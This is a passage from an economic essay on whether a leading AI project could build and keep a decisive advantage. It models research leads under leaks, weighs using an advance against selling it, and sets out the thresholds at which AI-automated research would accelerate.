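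His rule for shrinking the necessary lead time amounts to requiring a fixed lead of 900 ideas. That is a thirty-year lead when projects gain 30 ideas a year, and the three-year lead he considered sufficient when they gain 300. The leader in the example began 90 ideas ahead and is now 120 ahead, so it is closer to the 900 it needs even though its lead in time has fallen from three years to five months. The original argument wrongly assumed that the leader would stay three years ahead while everyone sped up, which would have required its lead to grow from 90 ideas to 900.

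So measuring power by ideas does not save the argument, though it does mean that a project's time lead can shrink without the project losing power. A fixed lead in ideas is also a questionable standard. A project with 1,900 ideas has nearly twice as many as a rival with 1,000, but the same 900-idea lead is less than 1 percent when the rival has 100,000. If power depends on the ratio, the leader has to keep adding to its hoard just to stay as strong relative to its rival.

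Time still matters because ideas take time to use. If the leader needs two years to build factories for a new weapon, and the follower learns the design after five months, the leader may build few or no weapons before the follower has them too. Software is different, since a project can run a better program on the computers it already has. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. In the replies to Kokotajlo's review, a reader pointed out that software turns ideas into abilities unusually easily, but that a strategic threat must eventually involve more than software. A lead of a few months could therefore help an AI project a great deal in hacking or AI research, but much less in making steel.

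The same reader thought that a leader might have an overwhelming advantage in one important ability or a moderate advantage in many. Both might come from the same number of ideas. If the easiest discoveries in each field come first, projects may also advance quickly in different fields and then slow down, so that one leads in weapons design while another leads in persuasion. Counting each project's ideas would not show these differences.

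### What leaks do to a lead

In Kokotajlo's model an idea is either public or private. Most secrets spread gradually, and economists have models for that. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers took up new techniques sooner. Their simplest model puts the techniques in use a fixed number of years behind the best available ones, with a shorter delay where managers are better educated. They found it unsatisfactory because people should adopt new techniques faster when they have more to gain. So they tried another rule, in which the speed of catching up is proportional to the gap:

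A′ = Φ(T − A).

T is the level of technology available, A is the level in use and Φ is the rate of adoption, which rises with education. If T grows at a constant rate λ, the gap between T and A, as a share of A, settles at λ/Φ.

With the adoption rate Φ at 0.1 a year and the frontier T growing at 2 percent a year, the frontier settles 20 percent above the technology in use, a delay of about nine years. If the frontier grows 100 times as fast while the adoption rate stays the same, it settles at 21 times the level in use, but the delay falls to a year and a half. If adoption also becomes 100 times as fast, the frontier is again 20 percent ahead, and the delay is about a month.

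Much therefore depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention. Kokotajlo expected it to lag behind, because spies still have to infiltrate an organisation and win people's trust. A reader added that leaking and spying may adapt only slowly to new technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic loss of time. But capable AI could speed up copying. A follower's AI systems could take apart the leader's products, search its publications for hints and test thousands of guesses about its methods, starting with clues that the inventor never had. A follower with much weaker AI, however, might find the leader's products hard to understand.

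Nelson and Phelps's follower only copies, whereas real followers also do research. An illustration in the same manner, with invented numbers, can include both. Let r be the leader's stock of usable ideas divided by the follower's, so that r = 2 means twice as many. Let D be the leader's edge, the difference between the growth rates that the two achieve through their own research. The follower also picks up a fraction d of the gap each year. As a share of the follower's own stock, the gap is r − 1, so leaks add d(r − 1) to its growth rate. The lead then changes according to

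r′/r = D − d(r − 1).

The lead stops changing when the leader's edge equals the follower's gain from leaks, which happens at

r = 1 + D/d.

With an edge of 0.5 a year, the leader settles at 1.5 times the follower's stock if the leak rate is 1, and at 6 times if it is 0.1. Better secrecy can widen the lead a lot, but slowly. Starting from 1.2 times the follower's stock, a leader with the lower leak rate needs about five years to reach 5 times, and the company's situation could change a lot in that time.

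Public research, which Kokotajlo compares to wind, has much the same effect as leaks. If the ideas published each year equal the follower's whole stock, and both projects can use them, the leader with a leak rate of 0.1 settles at about 1.7 instead of 6.

Leaks also affect how long a lead lasts if the leader stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower that advances by its own research and by copying a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. He distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. Gan uses a lag of six months.

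In a simple version of Gan's model, research speed is constant. If the gap is 100 points when the leader stops, the follower is at first gaining about 17 points a month, 13 from copying and a little over 3 from its own research. Copying slows as less remains to copy, so the follower takes twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at its initial pace. After six months it is still 31 points behind. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. He inferred this figure from the suggested lag and catch-up time, so it is only as reliable as those judgements.

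Copying alone never lets the follower overtake the leader. If the leader advances at speed ν, the follower's own research advances at speed a, and copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. The leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. It can easily do so in Gan's calibration, where the follower's own research would run at only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed from the same level of capability.

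A lead measured in time can shrink even when the gap in capability stays the same. Gan considers a pause in which neither side advances but both keep adding chips. A follower that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up, while one that waited two years would need only 5.7 months because it would have more computing power for its research.

### When a lead makes the leader faster

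So far the leader's edge has been constant. Private advances that speed up research would make it grow with the lead. The simplest assumption is that each extra unit of lead adds the same amount to the edge, so that D = e(r − 1), where e is the strength of the feedback. The equation becomes

r′/r = (e − d)(r − 1).

The lead grows faster and faster if e is larger than d, and disappears if e is smaller. With e at 0.6 and d at 0.4, an initial lead of 50 percent becomes infinite in the equation after about five and a half years, and a lead of 10 percent does so after about twelve. With the values swapped, a 50 percent lead halves in about two and a half years. The size of the initial lead affects how long these changes take, but not whether the lead grows or shrinks.

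Weaker feedback can still widen the lead if the leader also has a constant edge, such as more chips. With a constant edge of 0.5, a leak rate of 1 and no feedback, the lead settled at 1.5. Feedback of 0.5 raises this to 2, and feedback of 0.9 raises it to 6, the same level that a tenfold cut in leaks produced earlier. A project just below the threshold could get far ahead without an explosion, and in the early years an outside observer might have trouble distinguishing its growth from an explosion.

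In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) analyses a similar threshold for competing countries or blocs. He measures the gap in AI technology as a logarithm and assumes that it changes partly in proportion to its own size. When that proportion is negative, knowledge spreads and the gap closes; at −0.14 a year, the gap halves in about five years. When the proportion is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap.

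Sytsma's model also allows a lead to grow while knowledge is spreading. Countries that use AI more widely learn from that use and improve their technology, and better technology encourages wider use. When chips are plentiful, this feedback loop can widen the lead if the product of its two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close by themselves. For example, if the gaps would close at rates of 0.14 and 0.2 a year, the product of those rates is 0.028. If each effect has a strength of 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the follower catches up. If each has a strength of 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the leader pulls away. Comparing e with d for research alone would leave out this feedback loop.

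A companion post to *Decisive Economic Advantage* applies the idea to Britain, whose industrial lead spread abroad despite efforts to keep it at home. In the terms used above, Britain's e was below its d. Whether AI will follow the same pattern depends on which effects are stronger, and we can't determine that from the history of textile machinery.

The exact threshold depends on the convenient assumption that the feedback and the leaks both grow in direct proportion to the lead, so whichever is stronger at the start stays stronger. Sytsma notes that if followers catch up more vigorously when they are further behind, a gap that would have grown without limit instead approaches a very large but finite size. But a follower far behind may not understand what it steals, in which case leaks would weaken as the leader pulled away.

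The mathematical form of the leak can also change the answer enormously. With a constant edge of 0.5 and a leak rate of 0.1, the earlier formula gave a lead of 6 times. If the logarithm of the lead shrinks at the same rate, as technology gaps do in Sytsma's equation, a permanent edge of 0.5 gives a lead of 148 times. Sytsma does not predict such a lead, because he treats these edges as temporary. At a leak rate of 1, the two versions give 1.5 and 1.65 times. The models agree well about small leads but differ widely about the large leads that a decisive advantage would require.

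The formula with e and d also treats all ideas as equally valuable, although one important method may be worth more than a hundred minor ones. It includes only one follower and leaves out coalitions that might stop the leader or withhold their own research from it. It also assumes that the leader can keep hoarding and that a stolen idea is immediately useful, although a follower may lack the chips to use it.

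Finally, the formula assumes that leaks start immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, and finds that a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. With an edge of 0.5 a year and no leaks, six months of secrecy would increase the leader's relative stock by about 28 percent, and two years would multiply it by 2.7. If e is below d, the follower will close the gap once leaks begin, but the leader may have already used its lead by then.

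## When does a project gain more by using an advance itself than by selling it?

A project needs other resources, or complements, to turn a private advance into a product. A project with a private method for designing drugs still needs laboratories, trial patients and factories before it has a drug to sell. Its gain from using the advance depends on how many of these complements it has and how easily better AI can replace them. If other people own most of the complements, the project may earn more by selling the advance to the owners than by using it alone.

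### An unlimited advance with a limited effect

Let A stand for the quality of a project's AI and C for the amount of a complement, such as laboratory space. One simple formula for output Y is

Y = 2AC/(A + C).

When A and C are both 1, output is 1. If an advance raises A to 10 while C stays at 1, output rises to only 1.82. Raising A to 100 gives 1.98, and no increase in A alone can take output above 2.

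If output is instead the square root of AC, it still starts at 1, but the tenfold advance raises it to 3.16 and the hundredfold advance to 10. Output has no upper limit as the advance grows.

The two formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. The elasticity is one half in the first formula and 1 in the second. Both belong to a family that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use to compare theories of AI and growth. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

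Y = (½A^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Setting ρ to −1 gives the first formula, and letting it approach zero gives the square root. When ρ is negative, A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows, so further advances hardly matter and output depends almost entirely on C.

Better AI also makes the complement more valuable. In the first formula, doubling laboratory space raises output by a third when A is 1, but by 83 percent when A is 10. If each input earned what an extra unit of it adds, as in a competitive market, the laboratories' share of income would rise from 50 to 91 percent. An advance in AI could therefore make the owners of laboratories rich. A project with a secret advance still has to bargain with those owners, though it can bargain for more than the competitive price.

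### Weak links

Economists have used the same reasoning to argue that AI will speed up growth less than its abilities suggest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the inputs that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy. With an elasticity of σ, output would be multiplied by

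(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When s and σ are both one half, this gives 2, which is the ceiling in the laboratory example. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ still at one half, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in half of all paid work, with that half making up a third of the economy. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, total output rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half at 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75. Most of the estimates they cite, which measure how easily capital has replaced labour, lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

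The history of computers fits a low elasticity. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that people now have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. The share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, because the vast increase in the quantity of computing power did not make up for the fall in its price.

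William Baumol described the same effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, become a smaller part of the economy as their products get cheaper, while those that improve slowly, such as live entertainment, become a larger part. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In the laboratory formula, if A doubles every year and C grows by 2 percent, output grows by 35 percent in the first year but by 2.1 percent in the eleventh.

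A project faces a looser limit than a whole economy because it can buy complements that other people already own. It can also look for advances that replace a complement, such as a robot that does a laboratory technician's work. Jones and Tonetti find that such replacement explains most past growth. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, they would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth.

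If AI can do every essential task, bottlenecks no longer limit growth. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. When machines improve at the slower pace typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of essential tasks. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

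An AI with unlimited ability at one task is soon held back by the other tasks needed to produce a result. A project that keeps its AI private may therefore gain much more from a less impressive one that can take over one complementary task after another.

### Using, selling or both

Suppose the world has 100 units of complement, each producing 1 unit of output a year, and a project owns 5 of them. The project makes an unlimited advance, which raises the output of any unit that uses it from 1 to 2, as in the laboratory formula. If the project keeps the advance to itself, it gains 5 a year. If it sells the advance to the owners of the other 95 units and captures a tenth of their gain, it earns 9.5 a year.

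Selling brings in nearly twice as much, even though the customers keep nine tenths of the benefit. If the project could do only one of the two, selling would earn more as long as the project captured over 5.3 percent of the customers' gain (5 divided by 95). According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War captured 7 percent of the gain at first but only about 2.2 percent in total, because the advantage wears off. The project would earn 6.7 from sales at the first rate and 2.1 at the second. These are averages over very different inventions, and a company whose model is hard to copy could capture more.

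The answer also depends on how much of the complement the project owns. If it owned 50 of the 100 units, it would gain 50 from using the advance itself and only 5 from selling it. Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, calls this a fundamental economy of scale in profiting from research. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can use it for all its own output without finding a buyer or enforcing a patent, so larger firms have less need of the market for ideas.

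However, an idea is nonrival, so the project can usually both use the advance and sell it, gaining 14.5 a year. It has to choose only if it lacks the chips to serve both its customers and itself, or if selling would spoil the advantage of having the advance alone. In the second case, secrecy is justified only if that advantage is worth more than the 9.5 a year in lost sales.

A project that wants to dominate may care more about its share of the world's output than about its income. The two goals can call for different choices:

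| | Project's income | Everyone else's income | Project's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Keeps the advance private | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Uses and sells it, capturing 10% of buyers' gain | 19.5 | 180.5 | 9.8% |
| Uses and sells it, capturing 7% of buyers' gain | 16.7 | 183.3 | 8.3% |

If the project captures 7 percent of its customers' gain, selling the advance gives it a larger income than keeping it secret, but a smaller share. Selling is better for both income and share only once the project captures about 9.5 percent. Most profit-seeking companies would sell in either case, but a government that cares about its position relative to other countries might not.

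### Who profits from an invention?

In 1973 the British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, in the United States. Within six years it had lost its lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece attributes this to EMI's lack of complements, namely the extensive training and servicing that hospitals needed to use such a sophisticated machine. General Electric and Technicare could provide these, and they could study EMI's scanner and copy its essential features. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the company's losses drove it to accept a takeover.

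Teece argues that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can imitate it and who owns the complements. If imitation is hard and many suppliers offer the complements, the inventor can license the invention or hire the suppliers and keep most of the profit. If imitation is easy and a few firms control the complements, those firms may take nearly all the profit. An inventor in that position should try to buy the scarce complements, but may lack the money or the time. Hiring a partner that owns them is risky, because the partner may learn the technology and become a competitor.

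In Teece's account, secrecy works only if a firm can sell its product without revealing how to make it. Coca-Cola can do this with its syrup, but the inventor of the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best way to allocate resources, could not have done so once people had read about it.

Teece's example of industrial catalysts comes closer to a modern AI company. A chemical firm licenses a process and supplies the catalyst that makes it work. The customer promises not to analyse the catalyst, and analysing it would not reveal how to make it. If the customer breaks the agreement, the firm can stop supplying the catalyst, just as a company that offers its model through an API can cut off a customer. Unlike a catalyst, though, a model can help rivals make their own, because they can train on its answers.

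An API also avoids a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1962. Buyers want to know what a piece of information is before they pay for it, but once they know, they have no reason to pay. Through an API, customers can test an AI model without learning the method behind it.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that new products need some relief from competition. If rivals could copy a product perfectly and at once, nobody would recover the cost of inventing it. Winter adds that real competition never works that fast. Until imitators arrive, an innovator earns the difference between price and production cost on each unit, so a temporary monopoly can be enough to recover the cost of invention. If a model costs 100 to develop and earns 10 a month above its running costs, the developer breaks even after ten months, but loses 40 if rivals match the model after six.

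On a podcast from the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell applies this to language models. Companies keep spending on better models, but a competitor soon releases one that is better still, and customers quickly switch. He mentions worries about how long this spending can continue. In Schumpeter's account, innovations have to arrive slowly enough for each to earn back its cost, so very rapid progress could discourage the investment behind it.

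Using an advance internally depends less on a monopoly than selling it does. Bostrom's mining company kept profiting from its new technique after everyone had copied it, because it owned the ore. Similarly, a project that makes medicines with its own AI still benefits when the AI becomes common, though competition may lower the price of the medicines. A project with many complementary assets, such as the ore, can therefore keep profiting after it loses its secret. A project with only the secret lacks this protection, and may also most need the money from selling it.

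### When secrecy pays more

Selling an advance can still be worthwhile even if buyers copy it. If copies appear after six months, the project in the example has still earned 4.75 from sales and can keep using the advance itself. Selling would be a mistake if setting up the service had cost more than 4.75, or if the copies made the project's own use less valuable. An AI that predicts share prices is an extreme case of the second condition, because once everyone trades on its predictions, prices adjust and the owner's profit disappears.

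Selling technology to competitors can also lower the price of the seller's own products. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) compares this loss with the revenue from licences. A standard textbook model of competing producers shows how the balance changes with the number of companies. For example, a company that alone knows how to make a product earns 900. If it licenses one competitor, each earns 400, so even if the company takes all of the competitor's profit as a fee, it ends up with 800, less than if it had kept the technology to itself.

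Now suppose two companies have equally good technologies of their own and earn 400 each. If one of them licenses a newcomer, the three producers earn 225 each, and the licensor also collects the newcomer's 225, for a total of 450. The other company's profit falls from 400 to 225, so it bears much of the loss caused by a licence it did not sell. It can raise its income to 288 by licensing a newcomer too. Both original companies then earn 288, less than the 400 each earned before either sold a licence.

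A lone leader therefore has more reason to hoard its advances than companies in a close race do. Arora and Fosfuri point out that these companies would gain if they agreed to license less. They also find that research laboratories, which have few product sales to lose, license more than large producers do. But even a producer can earn a lot from licensing. Texas Instruments earned over $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, about as much as its total net income in those years.

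In Arora and Fosfuri's model, companies compete to sell both products and licences. A rival AI project can also use what it buys to make the next advance. Suppose the next advance would earn its finder 14.5 a year for three years, or 43.5 in all, and selling the present one would earn 9.5 before it becomes obsolete. If the sale raises the chance that a rival finds the next advance first by more than 22 percentage points, the project loses more than it earns from the sale. Few ordinary products would help a rival that much, but an AI that is good at AI research might. The project could sell to banks and hospitals and refuse AI developers, though a developer might still get access through someone else.

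Secrecy is also worth more if the project can buy or rent complements cheaply. Before anyone knows about the advance, an owner might rent out a unit of a complement for 1 unit of output a year, which is what it already produces. If the project rents ten more units at that price and doubles their output, it gains 10 a year, slightly more than the 9.5 from sales. Once the owners learn what the project can do with their property, they may ask for nearly the whole gain. Teece likewise suggests that an innovator might buy up capacity before announcing an invention.

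Winter describes a version of this plan in which the innovator buys complements at the old price and then opens the invention to others, which makes the complements more valuable. If the project bought 20 units and then gave the advance away, it would gain 20 a year from those units and 5 from the ones it already had. Winter notes that an innovator could in principle gain more than the invention's entire benefit this way and leave the rest of society worse off.

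However, some complements are hard to buy at any price. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. If an AI project found a way to improve those machines, ASML could demand much of the gain, or wait a few months for a competing project to make a better offer. The project's bargaining position would depend on how long its rivals needed to catch up.

Whether a project gains more by keeping an advance can also depend on how patient its investors are. An advance might earn 9.5 from sales this year, or lead to products worth 20 in five years if the project keeps it private. Investors who want a return of 10 percent a year value those products at 12.4 today and would rather wait, while investors who want 20 percent value them at 8 and would rather sell. A project that has run out of money for chips may have to sell even if its investors are patient.

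### Selling the second-best model

A project can sell a weaker model and keep its strongest for its own staff, which brings in revenue while giving rivals less to use or study. If the project makes 20 advances a year and sells each model six months after its staff start using it, its customers are always about 10 advances behind.

In the laboratory formula, the project loses little by keeping its best version and selling a weaker one. Suppose it uses the unlimited advance on its own 5 units and sells a version with an A of 10. Each customer then gains 0.82 per unit of complement instead of 1, and the project collects a tenth of that gain on 95 units, or 7.8 a year. With the 5 from its own use, it earns 12.8 a year, compared with 14.5 if it sold its best version.

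But the project also gains little by withholding its best model. Each of its own units produces 2 and each customer's unit produces 1.82, so its private lead gives it only a 10 percent advantage in output per unit. The advantage is small because of the same ceiling that makes the weaker model almost good enough for customers.

With the square-root formula, keeping the better model private costs much more and gives a much larger advantage. If the project keeps a model with an A of 100 and sells one with an A of 10, each of its units produces 10, each customer's unit produces 3.16, and the project gives up about 65 a year in sales. So customers would pay a great deal for a lead that would make the project far more productive than they are. If the project keeps its best model private anyway, it probably expects a benefit that ordinary sales do not measure, such as faster research or an advantage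 in a contest where the better system wins outright.

Competition limits how weak the public model can be. If a follower in the laboratory example offers customers a free model with an A of 8, each unit of complement produces 1.78 with that model. The leader's public model raises this to only 1.82, so customers will pay the leader at most 3.8 a year in total for it, instead of 7.8. The leader could still earn 9.5 a year from its best model, so holding that model back now costs 5.7 a year instead of 1.7. This gives the leader a stronger reason to release its best model. A leader far ahead of its rivals can therefore hold back more.

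The leader can also sell a strong model and reveal little about it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much a developer should disclose when disclosure helps customers adapt its model but also makes a later rival's model easier to adopt. In the paper's economic model, customers get better at adapting a developer's AI as they use it, and that experience is worth less if they switch. Meta changed how much it disclosed, releasing the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark in 2026.

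The best strategy depends on how much customers learn. If they learn little, the developer cannot keep them for long, so it discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can. If they learn more, it keeps the high fee but discloses less, so that the rival's model stays expensive to adopt. If they learn a great deal, it lowers the fee and discloses more, because customers with enough experience will stay anyway. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the developer's model fixed, so they do not show when a company should keep its best model to itself. But they do show that selling has a benefit the 9.5 leaves out, because customers who spend a year adapting one company's model become harder for other companies to win. A project that doesn't sell leaves those customers to get used to a rival's model.

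## Can private advances speed up the research that produces them?

A project that keeps its best model for its own staff gives up sales, and the most valuable thing it could get in return is faster research. Better AI can do more of the research that leads to still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that it may not follow, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

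Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this race with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers make AI researchers twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two of them. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 3 papers, the two AIs finish them in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes 4.5 papers, which four AIs write in just over a month. The doublings keep getting faster, and in the model progress becomes infinite after eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the AIs need 2, 6 and then 18 papers, and the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

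### When does research accelerate?

Economists describe the same race with an equation:

A′ = A^f (AC)^s.

A is the quality of a project's software, A′ is the improvement per year, and C is the project's computing power. The equation assumes that AI does all the research. If A doubles, each chip does twice as much research, so AC is the total research labour. The exponent s gives the returns to more labour. If s is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent f describes how past ideas affect new ones. When f is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more work than the last.

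Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

A′/A = A^(f+s−1) C^s.

With computing power fixed, the growth rate rises as the software improves only if f + s is greater than 1. If s is 0.6 and f is 0.5, the sum is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. If f is 0.25 instead, the sum is 0.85, and each doubling takes about 11 percent more time than the last.

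An acceleration of 7 percent per doubling does not look like an explosion at first. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take 3.7 years, and by then the growth rate is only twice what it was at the start. In the other case, ten doublings take 8.3 years. A project below the threshold can still improve very quickly for a while if it starts fast. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 percent longer, but the software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

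The starting speed depends on how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands.

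An AI as good as an expert might need more computing power to run than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought's rough guess is that fully automating AI research would cut the time in which AI software doubles in efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

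### What past research suggests about the threshold

Nobody can yet measure f and s for research done entirely by AI, so economists estimate them from research by people. The condition f + s > 1 is equivalent to s/(1 − f) > 1. That ratio, the return to research, is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. The return is 1.2 in the first case above and 0.8 in the second.

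The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers estimate how much stronger each new version is. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converted these gains into savings in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimated the return on that effort at 0.83, a little more than one standard error below the threshold.

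Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, reports central estimates above 1 for four other kinds of software: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Each estimate relies on a single data point, because the researchers had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people who had published on the subject. For the American economy as a whole, the return is only about 0.3.

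*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds an estimate for language models. Its central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, but the other two ranges extend below it, to 0.73 and 0.38.

Counts of papers or authors are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the people who improved language models. If effort outside the field grew more slowly than effort inside it, the true return is higher than the estimate. But computing power was also growing quickly in those years, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Forethought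 used judgement to adjust for such problems, raising its estimate to between 1 and 4 to include improvements missing from the data, then lowering it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stays fixed.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which average 1.4 for s and about zero for f, to calculate how fast an explosion would be. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But an s of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. The return to research determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. With the same return and an s of 0.6, each doubling would take 89 percent as long as the last, and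 the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

### Experiments also need computing power

In the equation, chips are used only to run AI researchers, but in practice researchers also need chips for their experiments. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, a 2022 study of two computer vision tasks, found that AI research depended notably more on capital than traditional research did.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the effect on the threshold depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, careful thought can make up for missing experiments and the threshold does not change. If it is exactly 1, s counts only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. With a labour share of one third, the first case above gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and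 each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last. If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and growth accelerates only if f alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider such a high f implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to chips. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and chips replace each other easily. But larger models may need larger experiments. When they counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10.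 A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

Both results come from the same 27 yearly observations, and some of the data are guesses. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent.

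Ho and Whitfill also consider the middle case, with an elasticity of 1. They estimate that OpenAI spends two-thirds of its research money on computing power, which cuts the return to research by two-thirds and puts all their central estimates below 1. Ho now thinks that software improves about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold used in the earlier calculation, though the rate could be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power, a tenfold rate gives a return of about 2, or 0.7 after the cut, which is still too low for an explosion.

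A bottleneck may still allow a large speed-up before it stops progress from accelerating. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson considers an elasticity of 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast.

Some apparent software gains may come from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the source of Ho's tenfold estimate, describes experiments comparing the Transformer with an older design. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the older design's computing power in small training runs, but only a twenty-sixth in runs thirty times as large. A project with a fixed supply of chips would not get these growing gains. Gains from better training data may depend less on scale, but Ho is unsure how much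 of the progress they explain. He expects strong bottlenecks, but still sees about a 15 percent chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year once AI does the research.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better algorithms don't reduce the number of chips a full-sized experiment needs, though, if a project uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model on the same chips.

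AI systems that do research might also choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) tests AI agents on research tasks and measures how efficiently they use computing power. A version of Claude Opus 5.0 that spent more effort on reasoning was 1.38 times as efficient as the model at its normal maximum effort, but the 95 percent range ran from 0.86 to 2.18, and the total cost rose by 53 percent. Reasoning also needs chips, so a project with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between its AI researchers and their experiments.

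Training the largest models can also take three months or more. Forethought suggests that a project could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, a project with a thirtyfold gain could train three times as fast and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

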